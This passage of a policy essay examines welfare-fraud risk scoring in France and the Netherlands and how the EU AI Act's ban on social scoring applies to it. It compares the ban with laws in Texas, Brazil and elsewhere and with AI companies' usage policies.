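The new model complicates the case because the challenged decision concerns the old one. La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court in February that the internal study covered both models. The group wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU's Court of Justice, whose answer would apply across Europe but would take longer. It expected a hearing in spring 2026 (*Algorithme discriminatoire de notation de la CNAF*, 2026), but the court had apparently not published a ruling by early December.

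Minutes of CNAF's own ethics committee (CNAF, 2025) record a warning that a court could treat the score as an automated decision if it largely determines whom the inspectors check, even with a person involved. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned similarly about credit scores.

In November 2026, La Quadrature du Net (2026) brought a separate lawsuit against the agreements that let police and welfare offices exchange information through local anti-fraud committees. The year before, it had revealed that the offices were checking claimants at the request of the police. These checks don't depend on the score, so if the police can choose whom a benefits office investigates, choosing the algorithm's variables carefully does little to protect those people.

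### Did scoring work better than the alternatives?

Agencies defend scoring by saying that they must somehow choose whom to check. Amsterdam's figures partly support them, because they show that caseworkers were biased too and that more than half of the caseworkers' investigations of applications found nothing wrong. Rotterdam also said that finding a mistake early is better for the claimant, who will have less to pay back.

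Left-wing members of the French parliament have proposed random selection as an alternative to scoring, in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale. It would apply where the office has no specific reason to suspect fraud. Random selection treats everyone alike, but the office would have to check more honest people to find the same number of errors.

In Rotterdam, random checks found some breach of the welfare rules in about 21 percent of cases, and the city's own evaluation rated its risk-scoring model 50 percent better than random selection. If that means a success rate of about 31.5 percent, 1,000 investigations based on the model would find about 315 breaches, and random selection would need about 1,500 investigations to find as many.

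| | Investigations | Breaches found | People investigated for nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1,000 | 315 | 685 |
| Random selection | 1,500 | 315 | 1,185 |

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". That seems too harsh if it spared 500 people an investigation. But the model spared some kinds of people more than others, whereas under random selection a migrant mother would have had the same chance of being investigated as anyone else. Whether 500 fewer pointless investigations are worth that unfairness depends partly on how unpleasant the investigations are, since a request for a bank statement is easier to justify than a search of someone's laundry.

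In France, score-led checks were about 6 percent of those that staff carried out in 2024, but they uncovered 26 percent of the frauds. This is the best evidence for scoring in any of these cases. It overstates what the score adds, however, because score-led checks made up 46 percent of in-person checks, which are more thorough and so find more. A fairer test would compare the random sample, in which 18 percent of files contained a large, lasting overpayment, with equally thorough checks of files that the score picked.

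CNAF detected €508.8 million of fraud in 2025, up from €449.2 million in 2024, but these totals cover every kind of check, so it is hard to tell how much came from the scores. Amsterdam expected Smart Check to save €2.4 million a year. The city spent roughly €535,000 on development and consultants, and ended the project before it could save anything.

### Bad data, poor design or the nature of the task

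Bad data partly explains what happened in Rotterdam, where the training data included almost no young people. It cannot be the whole explanation, because CNAF trained its model on a proper random sample and still found discriminatory effects, if La Quadrature du Net describes the internal study correctly.

Biased design does not explain everything either. Rotterdam chose some variables it should never have used, but Amsterdam avoided the most obvious ones and its system still made unequal errors.

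Missing safeguards explain the worst harm. The Dutch tax authority's mistakes would have been far less destructive if it had told parents why it suspected them, listened to their answers and asked them to repay only what they had been overpaid. The SyRI judgment also rests on missing safeguards. Adding safeguards is probably the most useful change a government can make, although it may not win the trust of the people who are scored. A study summarised in the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* found that a right of appeal only slightly increased benefit recipients' trust in AI decisions.

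Some of the problem seems to come from the task itself. A family with irregular work, a student child and several benefits has to report changes all the time, under rules that CNAF itself calls complex, so it has more chances to make a mistake than a family with one steady salary. Inspectors who follow an accurate score will therefore more often visit people with complicated lives and low incomes, even if those people are just as honest as everyone else. Calling the result a fraud score makes this worse, because it presents difficulty with forms as a sign of dishonesty.

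Governments can reduce those errors without scoring anyone. Since March 2025, CNAF has pre-filled income declarations throughout France with data from employers and other agencies, and it expects this to prevent many mistakes. However, it plans to use some of the staff time this frees for more checks guided by scores, and it has added a variable to the score for people who correct the pre-filled figures. According to CNAF (2025), a household that lowers the pre-filled income by at least €150 in two or more declarations is 2.9 times as likely to have a large overpayment. The agency says most such corrections are wrong, and it doesn't count those that a special unit has verified. But the variable gives claimants a reason not to correct an income that their employer overstated.

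Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam and opposed Smart Check, asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who have never applied. CNAF already uses its data this way to tell people about benefits they may be missing, and a wrong score there results in someone getting an unnecessary letter.

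## Whether a ban can separate social scoring from ordinary scoring

Article 5(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act has banned social scoring since February 2025. Lawmakers wanted to prevent the kind of citizen rating that many people associate with China, while still letting banks check whether applicants pay their debts. Because both kinds of score sum up a person from what they have done or what they are like, the ban distinguishes them by where the data came from and what a low score leads to.

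### How the ban came to cover companies

In June 2019, two months after publishing its ethics guidelines, the EU's expert group on AI recommended banning mass-scale scoring of individuals. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 was narrower. It would have banned AI systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, used to evaluate people's trustworthiness over time. The EU's data protection authorities welcomed the idea of a ban, according to Future of Privacy Forum, and warned that such scoring can lead to discrimination. They also pointed out that private companies, notably social media and cloud providers, hold vast amounts of personal data and could score people too. The member states extended the ban to companies in their negotiating position of December 2022, Parliament did the same in 2023, and the final act covers both public authorities and companies.

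The final text also dropped the word "trustworthiness", which may matter as much. A welfare office therefore can't argue, as it could have under the proposal, that the ban doesn't cover its fraud score because the score estimates a risk rather than anyone's trustworthiness.

### What counts as social scoring

The ban covers supplying an AI system for social scoring as well as using one. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) split the article into conditions, all of which must hold:

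- the system evaluates or classifies people "over a certain period of time"
- it relies on their social behaviour, or on personal or personality characteristics that someone knows, infers or predicts
- the score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment
- the treatment occurs in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or it is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour, or both

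Almost any AI-generated score relies on the kinds of information the ban covers. The European Commission reads social behaviour to include paying debts, volunteering and obeying traffic rules, and personal characteristics to include a person's address, income, health and type of car. The requirement that scoring take place over a period of time excludes little more than a one-off rating based on a single situation. The Commission illustrates this requirement with a refugee camp where cameras and motion sensors record people for a while and software estimates who might abscond.

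Worse treatment is also a broad idea. Being singled out for an extra inspection counts, even if the inspector finds nothing. Rewards can count too, because giving some people priority for housing moves others down the list. On this reading, the ban could cover a city that only rewards high scorers, which is the approach China's central government now prefers. But the European Commission would let an online shop offer faster refunds to customers who return few goods, since everyone else still gets the normal service.

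The score need not be the only reason for the treatment, so an agency cannot avoid the ban by having an employee approve the result. The score must play a "sufficiently important role" in the decision, but it can come from another organisation, much as in the SCHUFA case on automated decisions. Customer ratings of drivers or hosts fall outside the ban if a platform merely averages them, but may fall under it if an AI system combines them with other information about the person.

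However, the ban applies only to AI, which under the act excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. A scheme like Rongcheng's, in which officials deducted five points for a traffic ticket, would probably not break this article. Separate Commission guidelines on the definition of AI also exclude some uses of logistic regression, the usual method of credit scoring. The ban may therefore not cover the simplest of the Chinese point schemes that inspired it, though data protection and constitutional law would still apply to scores outside the ban.

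### Five cases

Most disputes will therefore be about the last condition, which covers unrelated contexts and disproportionate treatment. The table applies that condition to five cases, based on examples in the Commission's guidelines.

| Who scores, and how | Result | What decides the case |
|---|---|---|
| A government rates citizens on their social lives, purchases, online activity and bill payments, and low scorers have trouble borrowing, travelling and finding work | Banned | Unrelated contexts, and penalties out of proportion to minor faults |
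| A welfare agency predicts fraud partly from the nationality of a claimant's spouse | Banned | Unrelated context |
| A life insurer sets premiums using spending data from a bank | Banned | Unrelated context |
| A bank scores loan applicants on their repayment history | Allowed | Related context and justified treatment |
| A car insurer charges more when a device in the car records speeding | Allowed | Increase in proportion to the risky driving |

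The government rating is the easy case because it fails on both grounds. A person's social media posts affect their chances of getting a job, and paying a bill late can make it harder to rent a flat.

In the welfare case, the European Commission goes beyond the wording of the article, which compares the context in which the data was collected with the context in which the person is harmed. A spouse's nationality fits this comparison badly, because a welfare office may well already hold it lawfully. The Commission instead asks whether the information has any apparent connection with fraud. This is a test of relevance, and a variable cannot count as relevant simply because it improves the prediction, or nearly everything in a well-built model would pass. It is more useful to ask, as France's benefits agency does, whether the benefit rules can explain the link.

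Spending data has a fairly obvious connection with life insurance, since someone who regularly buys cigarettes and pays for skydiving lessons is probably more likely to die early. In its guidelines, the Commission assumes without argument that the data is unrelated. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a reason to treat it as unrelated: people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and passing it on wrongs them if it breaks those norms. Customers let a bank see their purchases so that it can run their account, whereas the driver accepted the device knowing that the insurer would use it to set the price.

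This explanation does not settle whether consent matters. Suppose the life insurer offers a discount to customers who agree to share their bank statements. Those who agree would know what the insurer was doing, but those who refused would pay more, and the article has no exception for consent. A court would have to decide whether a customer's agreement can turn an unrelated context into a related one.

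A bank can safely use repayment history because lending and repaying belong to the same activity, and because other law specifies what lenders may consider. The revised Consumer Credit Directive limits lenders to relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances, and prohibits them from using sensitive data or information from social networks. A postal code, for which the refused applicant in Siddiqi's textbook lost nine points, is harder to classify. It predicts repayment, but it is not obviously a financial circumstance. One of the European Commission's examples of a banned practice is a credit agency using "unrelated personal characteristics" to decide on a housing loan. A court is unlikely to treat the loss of nine points for an address as social scoring, but neither the article nor the guidelines clearly rule that out.

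The car insurance case depends on proportionality. Suppose drivers who often speed cost an insurer 30 percent more in claims. Raising such a driver's premium from €600 to €780 seems proportionate, while tripling it would not. Now suppose driving late at night also raises claims by 30 percent, and a nurse drives late because she works night shifts. A premium of €780 would match her risk too, but she has done nothing wrong. Under the article, the treatment must be proportionate to the person's behaviour and its gravity, not to the risk, so she could argue that any increase is disproportionate. The insurer would reply that a premium is a price, not a punishment. The Commission's example concerns speeding and other unsafe driving, so it does not settle her case.

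### Predicting crime from a profile

A related ban, in Article 5(1)(d), covers AI systems that assess the risk that someone will commit a crime, if they rely solely on profiling the person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. The act's preamble lists nationality, number of children and type of car as examples of such characteristics, and states that people should be judged on their actual behaviour. This is probably as close as EU law comes to accepting the complaint that scoring prejudges people. The European Commission thinks the ban is likely to cover a police tool that rates a child as a future offender because a brother or friend has a high score. But the word "solely" excludes many tools from the ban. Police may use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime, and a system can also fall outside the ban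 if it gives real weight to other facts. COMPAS takes account of previous convictions, so it would probably be classed as high-risk rather than banned. The ban also does not cover predictions about places, companies or administrative offences.

### Who enforces the bans

The fines are the same as for the manipulation bans, up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. Each member state decides whether and how much regulators may fine its public authorities. A government could therefore avoid a fine for breaking the ban, which was originally written for governments, although the regulator could still order it to stop.

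National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. According to *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026), they can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. During a check, the organisation has to show that its score is legitimate, that its data comes from the right context and that any worse treatment is justified. This is a considerable advantage over ordinary litigation, where the person with the low score usually has to find the evidence. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, and a 2026 amendment expanded its role.

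Enforcement began slowly. The act's rules on fines have applied since August 2025, but the authorities' powers to investigate took effect only a year later. In March 2026 the official list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 member states. The Future of Privacy Forum observed around the same time that no authority had announced any action over social scoring.

The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (May 2026) reviewed the list of bans and found too little practical experience to judge how well they work. Most of the member states that attended the Commission's consultation with them saw no need to change the list. Slightly more than a tenth of the 547 people and organisations that answered a public consultation wanted more bans.

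Authorities have begun to act on the bans since the summer, but apparently not on social scoring. By early December, none appeared to have announced a fine or an order over it. Denmark's digital agency announced in September that it had completed its first inspections for banned practices, in telemarketing among other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). In November, member states compared their experiences with the bans at a meeting of the AI Board, which brings together their representatives. The Commission, meanwhile, was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents involving their models, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

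### What the omnibus postponed

A score that the ban doesn't cover may still count as high-risk, the AI Act's next-strictest category. This category includes AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness, price life and health insurance, sort job applicants or determine access to public benefits. Their makers and users must manage risks, check the quality of their data and arrange for human oversight. Car insurance is not on the list, so the insurer's score based on recorded speeding is neither banned nor high-risk.

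These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. A week before that date, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and moved the start for credit scoring and most other listed uses to 2 December 2027. According to the law firm Cobalt, the start was delayed because technical standards and the Commission's guidelines were not ready. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the omnibus extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. This may make it easier for a lender to check whether its scores treat ethnic groups differently, which is hard without knowing who belongs to which group.

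The omnibus left the ban on social scoring unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent or material showing child abuse. These new bans have applied since 2 December 2026.

Because of the postponement, a credit score built with AI is, until December 2027, either banned, with a possible fine of 7 percent of turnover, or subject to none of the AI Act's duties designed for scoring. The GDPR and consumer credit law still apply and give applicants a right to an explanation and a review. But lenders do not yet have to carry out the act's fundamental rights impact assessment, which describes who could be harmed and what the lender will do about it. The Commission is collecting comments on a template for these assessments until 15 January 2027.

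### Bans in other places

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which 193 countries adopted in November 2021, states that nobody should use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The Recommendation is not binding and does not define social scoring. China adopted it, which suggests that a government can accept an undefined ban without believing that the ban covers its own practices.

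The Council of Europe's convention on AI, open for signature since September 2024, is meant to bind countries that ratify it, but it contains no ban. Each country must consider whether some uses of AI are so incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law that they call for a ban or moratorium. The convention also protects human dignity, and its explanatory report warns against reducing people to "mere data points". This is close to the 2019 principle that people are not objects to be scored, and it leaves governments about as much room for interpretation.

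A Texas law in force since January 2026 borrows much of the EU's wording, including the tests of unrelated context and disproportionate treatment. It is broader than the European ban in that it does not require the evaluation to extend over a period of time, and it also covers scores that infringe a constitutional or other legal right. But it applies only to government bodies, as the EU's 2021 proposal did, and only if they intend to assign a social score or something similar. This law would not stop the life insurer from using bank data, and a welfare agency could argue that it meant only to detect fraud. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and people with low scores cannot sue under it.

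A bill that Brazil's Senate approved in December 2024 also focuses on public authorities. It would stop them from ranking people by social behaviour or personality to decide on access to goods, services and public programmes, if the ranking is illegitimate or disproportionate. Kazakhstan's AI law, in force since January 2026, bans AI that rates people by their social behaviour. South Korea's law, which took effect the same month, places duties on high-impact uses such as loan screening but does not ban any practice outright.

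These laws mostly agree that a general government rating of citizens is unacceptable. They disagree about companies, which is where most scoring takes place.

### What AI companies forbid

Companies that sell access to language models also restrict the scoring of people. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to evaluate or classify people by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, and give social scoring and profiling as examples. Read literally, this is much broader than the EU's ban, because it has no test of context or proportion. It would stop a recruiter from asking ChatGPT to rank applicants by personality, which the AI Act would generally treat as high-risk rather than prohibited. Anthropic's narrower policy of September 2025 forbids scoring people's trustworthiness or social behaviour without notifying them or getting their consent. Both companies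 also require a human to review certain important decisions in areas such as finance and insurance.

An AI company can enforce its usage policies by closing a customer's account faster than a regulator can complete an investigation. But the company usually sees only what the customer types, not what happens afterwards to the people scored. A request to rate 50 people's reliability from their payment records looks much the same whether the customer plans to lend them money or decide who gets a flat, and under EU law that difference could decide whether the score is legal. The policies also give the people scored no right to an explanation or a hearing, and a customer can avoid the policies by running a model with openly available weights on its own computers.

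### Whether the ban covers anything that happens in Europe

One criticism of the European ban is that it forbids only a practice that doesn't occur in Europe. No EU government rates its citizens across their whole lives, and no regulator appears to have found a case. For its 2026 review, the European Commission examined 3,791 incidents from an international database, mostly taken from news reports between January 2024 and May 2025. It gave live biometric identification and emotion recognition at work as examples of incidents that the existing bans might cover, but did not include social scoring among them.

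Defenders of the ban can point to several European systems that resemble the Commission's examples. The guidelines cite the Dutch childcare benefits scandal in connection with an AI system that uses parents' income and dual nationality to sort them by suspected fraud. They also describe a job centre that scores unemployed people partly on marital status and chronic illness, and compare it with a Polish system that the authorities abandoned after it was ruled unconstitutional. In a third example, an agency profiles families and takes children away for reasons such as missed doctor's appointments. In 2018 the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe planned a points system for finding children at risk that also counted missed appointments, along with parents' unemployment, but the plan did not go as far as taking children away on those grounds.

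Critics could rightly answer that judges, journalists and politicians stopped all of these systems under existing law, without the AI Act. But this often took years. A regulator that can demand proof from the agency and act before anyone has lost money should be quicker. The ban also stops companies from selling such systems.

A better reason for doubt is that the Commission seems unsure how far the ban extends. Its review of incidents included an algorithm that flagged people on housing benefit for fraud and led to needless investigations. The Commission thought the high-risk rules probably covered this case, not the bans. Yet one of its examples of a banned practice is a public authority that looks for fraud in student housing grants using people's internet connections, family status and education. The choice of data may explain the difference, but the comparison gives a welfare office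 little help in working out whether its score is legal.

### Whether lenders and insurers can know where they stand

Lenders and insurers have the opposite complaint, that they cannot be certain when the ban might apply to them. The guidelines allow scoring for a specific, legitimate purpose if it complies with other law, uses data from a related context and leads to justified and proportionate treatment. These conditions mostly repeat those of the ban in reverse. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. A cautious company may avoid data it could legally use because the fine can reach 7 percent of turnover.

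Some of that caution would be welcome, since a life insurer probably should hesitate before buying people's bank records. But it could also hurt people whom scoring might help. A lender might consider using phone bills to assess applicants who have never had a loan. If its lawyers worry that phone use and borrowing are unrelated contexts, it may drop the idea and keep refusing people without a credit file, who would never learn that the rule had kept them from getting a loan.

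A common defence of vague rules is that companies find ways around precise ones. If the law listed forbidden data, a lender could replace a forbidden variable with a close proxy, such as postal code for ethnicity. For this reason, consumer law has long relied on broad terms such as "unfair", which courts gradually clarify. This works best when regulators bring cases, but they have not yet brought any on social scoring.

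The two criticisms are compatible. The conduct that the ban clearly forbids is rare in Europe, and for most of the scores that Europeans actually receive, it is unclear whether the ban applies. Consumer credit law suggests a way to reduce this uncertainty, because it specifies what information a lender may use and rules out some sources. Lawmakers could write similar lists for life insurance, car insurance and tenant screening, and keep the general ban for attempts to get around them. They would then have to decide openly whether an insurer may charge the nurse more for driving home at night.
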